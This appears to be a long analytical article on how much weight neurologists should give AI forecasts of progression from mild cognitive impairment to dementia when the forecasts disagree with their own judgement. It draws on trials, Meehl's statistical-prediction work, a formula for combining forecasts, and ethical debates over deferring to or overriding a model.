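| Patients | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the tool | Tool alone | "Nobody progresses" |
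|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 with an extreme DSI (18 progressed) | 12 found, 15 false alarms, 90% accurate | 11 found, 8 false alarms, 93% accurate | 14 found, 4 false alarms, 96% accurate | 0 found, 0 false alarms, 91% accurate |
| 226 with a DSI in between (66 progressed) | 44 found, 58 false alarms, 65% accurate | 39 found, 57 false alarms, 63% accurate | 39 found, 56 false alarms, 63% accurate | 0 found, 0 false alarms, 71% accurate |

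In the extreme group, the tool alone identified more progressors than the unaided clinicians and raised far fewer false alarms. Its accuracy was 6.4 points higher, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 10.7. Unlike the unaided clinicians, it was also more accurate than a rule predicting that nobody progresses. Clinicians who had the tool had accuracy between the two, and Bruun and colleagues conclude that they could have trusted it more. This is the trial's best evidence for deferring to the model, and a physician could act on it because they can see the score when making the decision.

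However, almost all the extreme scores were low. The reported predictive values imply that 185 of the 203 patients scored 0.2 or less, and four of them (2%) progressed. Only 18 people in the whole trial scored 0.8 or more, and 14 of them (78%) progressed. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to over 90%. A physician therefore has fair reason to trust a very low score, at least for the next year or two, but much less reason to trust a very high one.

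These patients were also easier to predict, since clinicians without the tool were right about 90% of them, against 65% in the other group. Most of the people who got worse, 66 of the 84, had scores in the middle. In that range, clinicians without the tool identified slightly more of the people who got worse than the tool did, with about the same number of false alarms. The 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI, whose invented results gave her a DSI of 0.60, would belong to the middle group. If her neurologist disagreed with a score like that, nothing in the trial suggests that the neurologist should defer to it.

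### Later comparisons, mostly of diagnosis

Since then, researchers have developed many models but rarely compared them with physicians. Byeon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, searched the literature up to March 2026 and found 71 studies that tested AI for diagnosing MCI. Byeon counted only eight that compared it with physicians. Most of these test diagnosis of a person's present condition, so they provide little evidence about forecasting.

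Byeon concludes that AI generally matched or exceeded the physicians, but the evidence is thinner than eight studies would suggest. The review's comparison table lists only seven, and three of those did not compare physicians and software on equal terms. One evaluated a speech program against standard cognitive tests. Another, TRACE4AD, used the clinicians' own staging as the reference standard, so the program could match the clinicians but not outperform them. The third compared PredictAD, an earlier program based on the DSI, with written diagnostic criteria.

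The most detailed of the remaining comparisons, by Araujo and colleagues in 2021, used 128 people with MCI and 203 controls in primary care. A small neural network had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, compared with 47% and 91% for a panel of two family physicians, a neurologist and a geriatrician. The network separated the groups better overall, but the physicians were also more reluctant to flag anyone. In a population where 10% of people have MCI, the same rates would make the physicians slightly more accurate than the network (87% against 85%), even though they would miss more than half of the cases.

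In other comparisons, the physicians had much less information than they would in a clinic. Two neuroradiologists who judged brain scans were right 57.5% and 70% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a program that used the same scans. Three junior neurologists who judged samples of people's language were right 41% to 49% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4. Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the neurologists' results suggest that they couldn't use this material at all. Neurologists normally talk to the patient and the family, and examine the patient.

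The largest study in the review tests whether a model can identify the cause of a patient's symptoms. In *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*, Xue, Kowshik and colleagues (2024) assembled records of 51,269 people from nine research projects. Their model uses whatever medical history, cognitive test results and MRI scans are available. It estimates the probability of normal cognition, MCI, dementia in general, and each of ten causes of dementia.

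Twelve neurologists each read 100 case files and scored every possible diagnosis from 0 to 100. Xue and colleagues then averaged each neurologist's score with the model's probability. They report that the combined scores ranked the cases 26% better on average than the neurologists' scores alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An improvement of that size would take a neurologist from 0.70 to 0.88. The researchers call the combined scores "AI-augmented" neurologists, but no neurologist changed a score after seeing the model's output.

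Averaging two judgements often helps because their errors partly cancel, so a second neurologist's scores might have helped too. The result suggests that the model's predictions contain information the neurologists lack, but it doesn't show how they would use that information. Clinicians in PredictND did see the output, and they barely improved. The 26% also gives each diagnosis equal weight, and the largest gain, 73%, was for prion disease, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders that only 114 of the 51,269 people had.

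The model was much weaker in people with MCI, the stage where a forecast would be most useful. Xue and colleagues tested how well its probability of Alzheimer's disease separated people whose impairment came from Alzheimer's from people whose impairment had another cause. They measured this by the highest value of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 at any cut-off, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The result was 0.57 among people with dementia but only 0.09 among people with MCI, so the model could barely tell which cases of MCI came from Alzheimer's disease. Its developers had trained it mainly to recognise Alzheimer's dementia.

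Physicians did see the output of StateViewer, a Mayo Clinic program that reads PET scans of the brain's metabolism. *How AI Could Help Doctors Diagnose the Right Dementia* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the program identified the right type of dementia 88% of the time in a study with scans from more than 3,600 people, and that radiologists who received its results were over three times more likely to be correct. If this refers to odds, as such figures often do, radiologists who were right half the time without the program would be right about three-quarters of the time with it. The task was again diagnosis, and it required a scan that many patients with memory problems never have.

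Researchers have also tested language models against neurologists on written cases. Barrit, Torcida and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized Large Language Model Outperforms Neurologists at Complex Diagnosis*, gave five cases from across neurology to 13 neurologists and to GPT-4 Turbo, which could search a set of neurology textbooks. Two senior neurologists marked the answers without knowing that some came from a model. The model scored 86% of the available points, the neurologists averaged 55%, and the best neurologist scored 81%.

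The gap was widest in the first part of each case, which asked for every plausible diagnosis. The model scored 85% and the neurologists 46%, but the neurologists had to rely on memory while the model had access to its textbooks. In the second part, the neurologists could look things up and had decisive test results, and they scored 71% to the model's 88%. Neurologists still in training did better than fully qualified ones (66% against 48%), which suggests that recent, broad study helped more on this test than experience with patients.

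The neurologists took the test in 2023 and the model is several generations old, so a current one would probably score higher. But the test would still measure how well it identifies the causes of present symptoms, from notes by someone who had already taken the history and chosen what to write down. *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease*, a review from October 2026, found only limited evidence on how such models fit into clinical work, including whether they improve decisions.

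### A blood test against physicians

Physicians were also much less accurate than a blood test at detecting Alzheimer's pathology. In a conference abstract, Palmqvist, Salvadó and colleagues (*Evaluation of the prospective use of blood biomarkers for Alzheimer’s disease*, 2025) compared Swedish physicians with a test that combines p-tau217 and two forms of amyloid into one score. After a standard assessment, primary care physicians were correct about Alzheimer's disease in 58% of their patients, and the test in 89%. Dementia specialists were correct in 74% of theirs, compared with 90% for the test.

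The full paper, published in *JAMA* in July 2024, has similar figures. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, primary care physicians were right 61% of the time and specialists 73%, while the test was right 91% of the time in both primary and specialist care. Accuracy is a fairer measure here than in PredictND because about half of the patients in the abstract had the pathology, so predicting that nobody had it would be right only about half the time.

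The primary care physicians had a difficult task, though, because they had to infer amyloid status from an examination, cognitive test results and a CT scan, none of which shows amyloid. The blood test measures proteins that are also found in spinal fluid, which the researchers used to judge amyloid status. The physicians' poor results therefore mainly show how valuable that measurement is. Several of the researchers also work for C2N Diagnostics, which sells the test.

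In a follow-up study, physicians reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing the blood test result. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) presents interim results for 1,310 Swedish patients with MCI or dementia and 165 physicians. Accuracy rose from 65% to 93% among primary care physicians and from 74% to 89% among specialists. Specialists also assessed the primary care patients independently. They were more accurate than the primary care physicians before the test (76% versus 65%) and about as accurate afterwards (94% versus 93%).

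Like PredictND, this study recorded physicians' judgements before and after they received new information, but the outcome was very different. Primary care physicians changed their diagnosis for 30% of patients, and their accuracy rose by 28 points. If both figures cover the same patients, almost every change must have been a correction, whereas nearly half of the changes in PredictND were mistakes. The quality of the information probably explains much of the difference. The blood test gave physicians new and usually correct information about the current state of the patient's brain, whereas PredictND rearranged results that clinicians already had to answer a harder question about the future.

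Setting uncertain results aside improves the blood test's figures, as it did the DSI's. *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, a 2025 study of 1,767 people in Sweden, Spain and Italy, used an automated version that measures p-tau217. With a single cut-off, the test was 85% accurate in primary care. With two cut-offs, and results between them treated as uncertain, accuracy rose to 92% to 94% across primary and specialist care, but 12% to 17% of patients got no clear answer.

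Researchers have begun to use p-tau217 for forecasting as well. Alzheimer Europe's *Results presented at AAIC 2026 show that a blood test may help* reports that people whose level was just above average had a 15% risk of cognitive impairment within five years and a 45% risk within ten. These risks could help a physician plan, but more than half of this group would be expected to remain unimpaired at ten years. That makes the forecast much less certain than the detection of pathology, where the same kind of test is 90% accurate.

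### When physicians supply the right answers

Many of these comparisons use another physician's diagnosis as the reference standard. *From clinical judgment to biology*, a 2026 opinion article, puts the accuracy of clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease at about 70% when compared with autopsy findings, even in specialist centres. One reason for the errors is that many patients have several diseases at once.

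If a model recognised Alzheimer's disease perfectly, but researchers scored it against clinical diagnoses that were right 70% of the time, it would appear to misdiagnose 30% of patients. A model that copied the clinicians' diagnoses, including their mistakes, would score 100%. This kind of study therefore can't show that a model is better than the clinicians whose diagnoses it is scored against.

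Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their model could have learned clinicians' errors, because the diagnoses they used for training came from clinicians and may be uncertain or inconsistent. They also checked the model against evidence that doesn't depend on a clinician's opinion. It gave higher probabilities of Alzheimer's disease to people with positive amyloid or tau tests, and to people whose brains showed more advanced Alzheimer's changes at autopsy. This makes it less likely that the model only reproduces clinicians' judgements, but it doesn't show that the model would be more accurate than neurologists if every diagnosis were checked by autopsy.

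Researchers can get clearer answers by choosing clearer cases, but this also makes the test easier. Spichak describes an MRI program that distinguished Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies 99% of the time, in a study where everyone with Lewy body dementia had tested negative for amyloid. Many patients in ordinary clinics have both kinds of damage, and the developers do not yet know how well the program works for them.

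Labels based on medical records are even less certain. In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* (October 2026), two people independently judged whether each of 100 passages from doctors' notes described a cognitive concern, and they disagreed on ten. Even a flawless program would have appeared wrong on some of those ten, whichever reader's answers were used to score it.

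A January 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* shows how much a system's score can depend on the cases it is tested on. Researchers built a system of five cooperating AI programs to search doctors' notes for signs of cognitive problems. The system screens for existing problems, so the study doesn't test forecasts either. The researchers used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients, according to *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where they work. Sensitivity was 91% in a balanced sample but fell to 62% in a more realistic one, where a third of the cases were positive. Specificity in the more realistic sample was 98%.

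Experts then reread the records on which the system and the original reviewers disagreed. Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?* reports that the experts did not know which judgement was the system's, and that they sided with the system in 44% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* applies the 44% to the 16 cases that the system seemed to have missed, which makes seven. The hospital group's statement gives 58% for the disagreements overall.

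The system missed 16 cases at a sensitivity of 62%, so there were about 42 positive cases and it flagged 26 of them. If seven of the 16 misses were never positive, it flagged 26 of 35, and its sensitivity rises to 74% with no change in its output.

That correction may be too generous, because the experts reread only the disagreements. Any case that the system and the reviewers had both got wrong still counted as a success. Live Science reports that the experts often backed the system because it had not flagged patients whose notes described no memory problems or confusion, even when a diagnosis of cognitive decline appeared elsewhere in the record. The original reviewers had the complete records, while the system had only the notes, so its answer could fit the notes and still be wrong about the patient.

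Forecasts of dementia have a somewhat different weakness: dementia is defined by what a person can no longer do, so no autopsy can settle when it began. In PredictND, a clinician decided the outcome at follow-up, based on at least a short cognitive test, a rating of daily function and an interview, which took place by telephone for 21 patients. Bruun and colleagues counted the few patients who improved as stable, and they accept that some who entered the trial with MCI may already have had mild dementia. The follow-up clinician did not see the earlier forecasts, which prevented one obvious bias, but two careful clinicians could still disagree about whether a patient who now needs help with her bills has dementia.

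## How much weight each judgement should get when they disagree

Psychologists compared formulas with experts long before anyone tried to forecast dementia from a brain scan. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula had predicted the same outcomes. The clinicians always had the formula's data, and in several studies they had more. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one study, and a later correction turned that one into a tie.

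Meehl was comparing two ways of combining information, by formula and by a person's judgement. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) calls these statistical and clinical prediction, whatever kind of data is used. A formula can include a neurologist's rating of a patient's mood, and a neurologist who reads a blood result and then decides what to expect is still predicting clinically. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer for the same data, while a physician may weigh the same facts differently on different days. Its weights are also based on known outcomes, whereas a neurologist may never learn what happened to a patient who moves away.

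In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared formulas with expert judgement. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in between a third and almost half of the studies, and the experts clearly beat them in at most one in six. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue from this kind of evidence that experts would sometimes do better to use "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the result.

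This record is a weaker guide to dementia than the number of studies suggests. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's remark that nearly all the early studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl wanted more research into when each method works better. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that the comparisons took place in the laboratory and tested single decisions, whereas a neurologist can revise a forecast at the next visit. The PredictND trial partly meets this objection because it used real patients in memory clinics, where the tool and the clinicians performed about equally well. The older studies are a good reason to take a validated formula seriously, but they don't establish how much weight a particular score should get when a particular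 neurologist disagrees with it.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should stick with the formula, because it has no term for broken legs. They are too rare to matter in most people's data, but this one determines whether the professor will go.

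Emergency physicians regularly learn relevant facts that a risk score leaves out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A standard risk score for patients with bleeding in the gut doesn't include them. The patient's medical record may not mention them either, but a physician can find out by asking.

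In a memory clinic, some of these facts would make the model's input wrong. The patient may have taken a sedative before her memory test, left her hearing aid at home or answered in her second language. Her score then doesn't measure her usual memory, and the model compares her with the wrong earlier patients. Other facts change what is likely to happen to her. A rare inherited mutation that almost always causes Alzheimer's disease would make a reassuring prediction irrelevant. Advanced cancer would make her less likely to progress to dementia within five years, because she may not live that long.

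The 72-year-old woman with amnestic MCI has depression and sleeps badly, and her neurologist cites both as reasons to set aside the model's flag. But depression is a much less decisive reason than a broken leg. It is common in memory clinics and varies in severity. It can lower test scores, but in later life it is also associated with a higher risk of dementia and is sometimes an early sign of it. If the model's validation study included patients with depression, the published predictive value already reflects their outcomes. To justify setting the flag aside because of depression, the neurologist would need to know whether flagged patients with depression progress less often than flagged patients without it.

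A physician can also be convinced that a patient is an exception and be wrong. Many people who come to a memory clinic are anxious, grieving, taking several medicines or short of sleep, so a neurologist who looks for an explanation other than disease will usually find one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions. In PredictND, rising confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, so a physician's confidence does little to identify the real exceptions.

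It is more reliable to count how often a neurologist's overrides prove correct. In the clinic where 63% of flagged patients progress, a neurologist who overrode flags at random would be wrong 63% of the time. If missing a progressor and raising a false alarm are equally bad, overriding flags improves on the model only if more than half of the patients whose flags are overridden stay free of dementia. A clinic can check this by recording each override, with the reason, before anyone knows the outcome.

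### A rule for combining two forecasts

Most disagreements involve no decisive fact on either side. The model's flag is some evidence that the patient will progress, and the neurologist's doubt is some evidence that she won't. One formula combines them:

log-odds of progression = log-odds of the base rate + a × log(likelihood ratio of the model) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the physician's view)

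The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The base rate in the woman's clinic is 30%, so her odds before anyone looks at her results are 30 to 70, or 3/7. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding suggests that a patient will or won't progress. It is the share of progressors who have the finding divided by the share of non-progressors who have it, so a finding with a ratio of 1 is useless. The hypothetical model flags 80% of the people who will progress and 20% of those who won't, which gives its flag a likelihood ratio of 4. If the neurologist predicts stability for 40% of those who will progress and 80% of those who won't, that prediction has a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

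The weights a and b set how much each finding counts. A weight of 1 counts it in full and a weight of 0 ignores it. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the calculation is easy to do with plain odds, where a weight of 0.5 means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio. In the table, the model's flag counts in full (a = 1) and the weight on the neurologist's view (b) varies.

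| Weight on the neurologist's view | Calculation | Odds | Chance of progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, the view adds nothing | 3/7 × 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
| b = 0.5 | 3/7 × 4 × √0.5 | 1.21 | 55% |
| b = 1, fully independent | 3/7 × 4 × 0.5 | 0.86 | 46% |

The neurologist's view alone would put the patient's chance of disease at 18%. The combined estimate is much higher, even when that view gets full weight, because the model's flag is the stronger evidence.

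A weight of 0 means that the neurologist's view adds nothing useful to the model's output, perhaps because both depend on the same memory test. Even a neurologist who forecasts well can get a weight of 0. The two judgements are independent if, among patients who will progress, the neurologist is equally likely to expect stability whether or not the model has flagged them, and the same is true among patients who won't progress. The next table shows what would happen to 1,000 patients if the judgements were independent.

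| Who predicts progression | Patients who progress | Patients who do not | Share who progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and neurologist | 144 | 28 | 84% |
| Model only | 96 | 112 | 46% |
| Neurologist only | 36 | 112 | 24% |
| Neither | 24 | 448 | 5% |

The woman is in the second row. The first row shows why averaging the two forecasts is a poor substitute for the rule. Among patients with both a flag and a neurologist's prediction of progression, 84% progress. Averaging would give about 60%, because a flag alone implies a 63% chance of progression and the neurologist's prediction alone implies 56%. The average is too low because two independent warnings are stronger evidence than one.

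The model's weight, a, can also be less than 1. If the developers trained the model on younger patients or people with fewer other illnesses, its flag may be weaker evidence in this clinic than the published likelihood ratio suggests. With a = 0.5, the ratio of 4 falls to 2. If the neurologist's view still counts in full, the two findings cancel out and the patient's chance returns to the base rate of 30%. If a sedative has made her test scores unreliable, a should be close to 0, since a flag calculated from them is hardly evidence.

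### Estimating the weights

A clinic can estimate the weights a and b from its own patients. Each physician writes down a forecast before seeing the model's output, and the clinic waits to see who develops dementia. A statistician then uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to find the weights that best fit the results. The clinic should test these weights on later patients, because with few cases the fit partly reflects chance.

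The weight b is specific to a particular group of physicians working with a particular model. If the developers add a depression scale to the model, b may fall even though the neurologists are as good as before. PredictND collected suitable data, but only 84 of its patients progressed, and an estimate of b from so few could easily be far off.

A simpler check uses only the patients the model has flagged. If the neurologist's view is fully independent of the model's, 84% of the patients the neurologist also expects to progress will do so, compared with 46% of the others. If the neurologist's view adds nothing, 63% of each group will progress.

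Comparing the overall accuracy of models and physicians can't replace this check. Alur and colleagues show why with a simplified case in which two things affect an outcome. The algorithm has precise data on one of them and none on the other, while the expert observes both but notes only whether each is high or low. The algorithm can be much more accurate even though the expert's forecast contains information that no algorithm could extract from the same data.

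Their test for such information uses pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical but whom a physician treated differently, for example by sending one home and admitting the other to hospital. If the physician knows nothing relevant beyond the recorded data, only luck determines whether the right patient was admitted, so swapping the two decisions should remove errors about as often as it adds them. If swapping mostly adds errors, the physician probably knew something relevant that wasn't recorded.

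Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with bleeding in the gut. They compared the physicians' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only 42% later needed urgent treatment, died or had to return to hospital. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients, and they admitted 99% of those who needed to stay. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients and would have included 98% of those who needed to stay.

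The score was arguably better, but the physicians knew something that it lacked. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would have made no difference because the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision. The physicians' extra knowledge therefore made a visible difference in only a small share of pairs.

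Because a model's output can serve as the recorded data, a memory clinic could pair patients with the same DSI and see whether neurologists can tell which of the two will progress. The clinic would have to account for treatment, because a neurologist who suspects depression will treat it, and if the patient then stays well, the forecast may look right partly because of the treatment. Alur and colleagues accept that their test doesn't deal with decisions that change the outcome. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), a follow-up by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, extends the idea to groups of patients who look alike to an algorithm, and uses the expert's opinion to distinguish patients within each group. The weight on a neurologist's view could then be high for some groups and zero for others.

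### When the model and the physician read the same scan

The August 2026 study from Amsterdam measured how much a model's information can overlap with a human judgement. De Vries and colleagues followed 799 patients, 412 with subjective cognitive decline and 387 with mild cognitive impairment, for a median of 3.2 years, and 235 developed dementia. They tested what brain age added to the visual ratings of brain scans from routine care. Their brain age measure was the gap between the patient's real age and the age that software estimated from the same scan.

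They reported a hazard ratio, which here is the number by which the rate of developing dementia is multiplied for each extra year of apparent brain age. Among patients with SCD, the ratio was 1.09 after the researchers accounted for age, sex and a short cognitive test, and adding the visual ratings did not change it. A brain that looked five years older was therefore associated with a rate about 54% higher.

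Among patients with MCI, the ratio was 1.03 before the researchers added the visual ratings and 1.01 afterwards, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.04. The weight on the software's estimate in the combining rule therefore fell by about two thirds. Shrinkage is often visible to a trained eye by this stage, so raising a forecast for both the ratings and the brain age would count much of the same shrinkage twice.

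How much the software adds also depends on which other tests the patient has had. In SCD, adding brain age raised the score for ranking patients from 0.75 to 0.80 (0.5 is chance) when the only other information was age, sex and the cognitive test. The gain was less than half as large once the researchers included the visual ratings. When they also included amyloid status, the score was 0.84 with or without brain age.

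The study's second program, cNeuro, overlapped less with the visual ratings, with its hazard ratio in MCI falling only from 1.06 to 1.04 when they were included. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it. The comparison study *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging* found that, in people with normal cognition, several brain-age programs predicted decline about as well as a plain measurement of grey matter, as did a simple model without any brain measurement. The programs did slightly better in people with MCI. Only 65 of the 857 people in the analysis of normal cognition declined, so its estimates are uncertain, and people with normal cognition in a research project may differ from patients who come to a memory clinic because they are worried. A clinic that used weights from either study could easily get them wrong.

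Neither study measured how much weight a neurologist's forecast deserves. De Vries and colleagues point out that a radiologist takes in more than the rating scales record. A neurologist also talks to the patient and her family, which may supply information that isn't in the scan.

### Deferring, overriding or asking a colleague

Philosophers and ethicists mostly discuss these conflicts without numbers. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort the existing proposals into three approaches: the physician defers to the model, overrides it or asks a colleague. They test all three on a hypothetical emergency.

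A 75-year-old patient arrives with sudden breathlessness, and a scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. Blood thinners would treat it, but the patient has bled from the gut before and has chronic kidney disease. PE-TER, an imaginary AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to give no drug and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines allow either choice.

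In 2021, Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued that a physician faced with a more accurate AI system has an epistemic obligation to align their verdict with it. They acknowledged the drawback that a physician who does this may no longer be practising patient-centred medicine. They also accepted that practical know-how can sometimes excuse departing from the model, but they expected the physician to justify doing so.

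Under this position, the forecast for the 72-year-old woman is the model's 63%, regardless of the neurologist's doubts. For that to be justified, the model must forecast better than the neurologist for patients like her. PredictND offers some support for this when the DSI is very low, but none for a middling score such as her 0.60. Even a more accurate model wouldn't be reason enough to ignore the physician. The emergency physicians were arguably less accurate than the bleeding score, but their views still contained information that the score didn't. Full deference makes sense only if the physician's view adds nothing once the model's output is known, or if attempts to use that view introduce more errors than they remove.

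Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens made a milder argument in 2020. They imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer, each with similar confidence. They thought it would seem reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because the algorithm's developers had probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. But developers train a model of progression on what later happened to patients. The woman's flag therefore doesn't reflect the opinions of several experts, and her neurologist has to judge the model by its record.

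Pozzi and colleagues object that people often exaggerate how far AI outperforms physicians, and that good performance on a test doesn't make a system an expert. Dr Parker has heard about the patient's earlier bad experiences with blood thinners and can see that the patient is stable. PE-TER has compared the patient with many similar ones but lacks this information. The objection is strong against always deferring to the model, but weaker against giving its output a large weight, since that leaves room for whatever the patient has told the physician.

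The opposite approach lets the physician override the model, as many guidelines require, including the World Health Organization's guidance on AI. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidelines don't explain when to use this power, so a physician who dislikes algorithms may discard good advice. They cite a 2015 accident at the British theme park Alton Towers, where staff overrode a roller coaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. A system that detects a stopped carriage is far more reliable than any forecast of dementia, so the accident shows that overriding can do harm but is weaker evidence of how often it would in a clinic.

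If the woman's neurologist overrides the model and keeps the original forecast, her estimated chance of progression stays at 18%. This ignores a flag that is four times as common among patients who progress as among those who don't. Having the authority to override the model doesn't by itself justify doing so in this case. The neurologist can make the final decision and still give the flag its full weight, which would raise the estimate to 46%.

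In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement": if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, a second physician should give an opinion. Two physicians can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility for the result, which Kempt and Nagel think a physician and a machine can't do. Pozzi and colleagues reply that the embolism patient may not have time for another consultation, and that a second physician may only add a third recommendation. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a similar case of a 68-year-old whose symptoms could indicate a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach problem.

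Time is less of an obstacle in a memory clinic, where a forecast covers years, but finding enough specialists is a bigger one. In the table of 1,000 patients, the model and the neurologist disagree about 356, who would each need a second neurologist. The rule would also leave wrong predictions for 52 patients unchecked, because the model and the first neurologist agree on them. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the proposal on this ground too, citing work on "false confirmation", in which a physician becomes surer of a mistake because the model made the same one.

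A second opinion could help the woman if it is independent. Suppose an equally skilled neurologist examines her without knowing what the first neurologist or the model predicted. Her chance of progressing drops from 46% to 30% if this neurologist also expects her to stay stable, and rises to 72% if the neurologist expects her to progress. A colleague who only reads the first neurologist's notes will probably repeat any mistakes in them, so that opinion should move the estimate much less. A new measurement, such as a test for amyloid, may be more useful than another opinion on the existing ones.

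### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that physicians should identify the kind of disagreement before deciding how to handle it. A physician and a model may have different evidence, or they may weigh the same evidence differently. They may also balance the risks differently. For example, PE-TER's full dose guards against the clot, while Dr Parker is cautious because of the risk of bleeding.

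The woman's neurologist should start by checking that the two forecasts cover the same period and the same conditions. The model's flag covers five years and dementia of any kind. A neurologist who says she will "probably be fine" may be thinking of the next year or two, or may only mean that she doesn't have Alzheimer's disease now. Both forecasts could then be correct, and combining them with a formula would make no sense.

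If the two judgements do concern the same outcome, the neurologist can look for evidence that only one side has. For example, the model has no information about her mood or sleep, and the neurologist may not have noticed how small her hippocampus is for her age. They may also have used the same evidence but weighted it differently. Suppose both used her poor recall score, but the neurologist gave it less weight because depression could explain it. If she recovers from the depression, the neurologist can repeat the recall test. If her score improves, the neurologist was probably right to discount the first one, and should give the model the new score. If it is still poor, the neurologist has lost the main reason for doubting the flag.

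Some disputes will be about what to do rather than the prediction. A neurologist may accept that a patient has a 50% chance of dementia and still not want to order a test that could frighten her. More data won't settle whether to test, because that depends on what the patient stands to gain and lose and on what she wants.

Pozzi and colleagues also argue that physicians needn't always resolve a disagreement, and that it can be useful because it can alert them to real uncertainty and prompt another look at the evidence. The woman's clinic could treat her depression, review her in six months and encourage her to put her affairs in order whether her chance is 46% or 63%, so it wouldn't need to choose between the two estimates. But a clinic that offers an amyloid test only to patients whose risk is above 50% has to decide whether her risk is above that threshold.

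Their own solution to the embolism case is less convincing. They suggest that Dr Parker might take PE-TER's output into account and choose a shorter course of blood thinners, which lies between the two original plans. This may be a sensible treatment, but Dr Parker would need evidence that it works for patients like this one. It isn't a good choice just because it lies between the two plans. Although a compromise between two probabilities can be a better estimate than either, a compromise between two treatments can carry the risk of bleeding and still give too little protection from the clot.

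The causes of disagreement probably vary too much for one standard procedure to suit every decision about treatment. Forecasts are a narrower problem, because after five years a clinic usually knows whether the patient developed dementia, even if two clinicians might date its onset differently. The clinic can therefore learn from past disagreements how much weight the AI and the physician each deserved, and use those weights as a starting point for the next patient.

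### Whether the physician must be able to explain the forecast

Physicians owe patients reasons, and of the arguments against deferring to AI, this one relies least on accuracy. If the woman asks why her neurologist now expects her to decline, "because the software flagged you" sounds inadequate. Pozzi and colleagues connect this to responsibility. They argue that a physician should be able to reconstruct the reasons behind a decision, but many AI systems are opaque, meaning nobody can follow how they get from the data to the output.

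Alex John London gave the best-known reply in 2019. Physicians often rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before scientists discovered how it relieves pain, and this was justified because they had evidence that it worked. London argues that carefully validated accuracy can justify relying on an opaque model in the same way.

The two sides partly mean different things by "reasons". A patient may want to know why she should believe the forecast, or why her memory is likely to get worse. A properly tested model can answer the first question, even if it is opaque. The neurologist could tell her that of every 100 patients the model flagged at this clinic, 63 developed dementia within five years. That is a reason to believe the forecast, and it may be a better one than a fluent account of her symptoms from a neurologist who has never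 checked how often such accounts are right. It doesn't explain what is happening in her brain, but the neurologist may not know that either.

But London's argument depends on the validation. A drug usually reaches patients after trials in large numbers of people, while BrainSee's validation study was small and its patients were mostly white. The software has hardly any record with patients unlike those in the study, so the neurologist can't rely on its record for them, and an explanation of the output wouldn't make up for the lack of evidence.

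Software that generates an explanation after the fact may not help much either. Pozzi and colleagues cite doubts that such explanations improve users' understanding, and signs that they can make an output seem better justified than it is. They also mention Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma's proposal to judge an opaque system by indicators of its reliability, without trying to look inside it.

There is still a practical reason to prefer a model whose workings the neurologist can see. To decide how much weight the woman's flag deserves, the neurologist needs to know whether it depends on the evidence in doubt. This is easy to check with the DSI. Without the recall test, her score would have been too low for a flag, so if depression explains her poor recall, little support for the flag remains. BrainSee's published documents don't show how much her cognitive scores contribute to its output compared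 with her scan, so the neurologist could find out only by rerunning the software with new scores.

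## What physicians do with a model's advice

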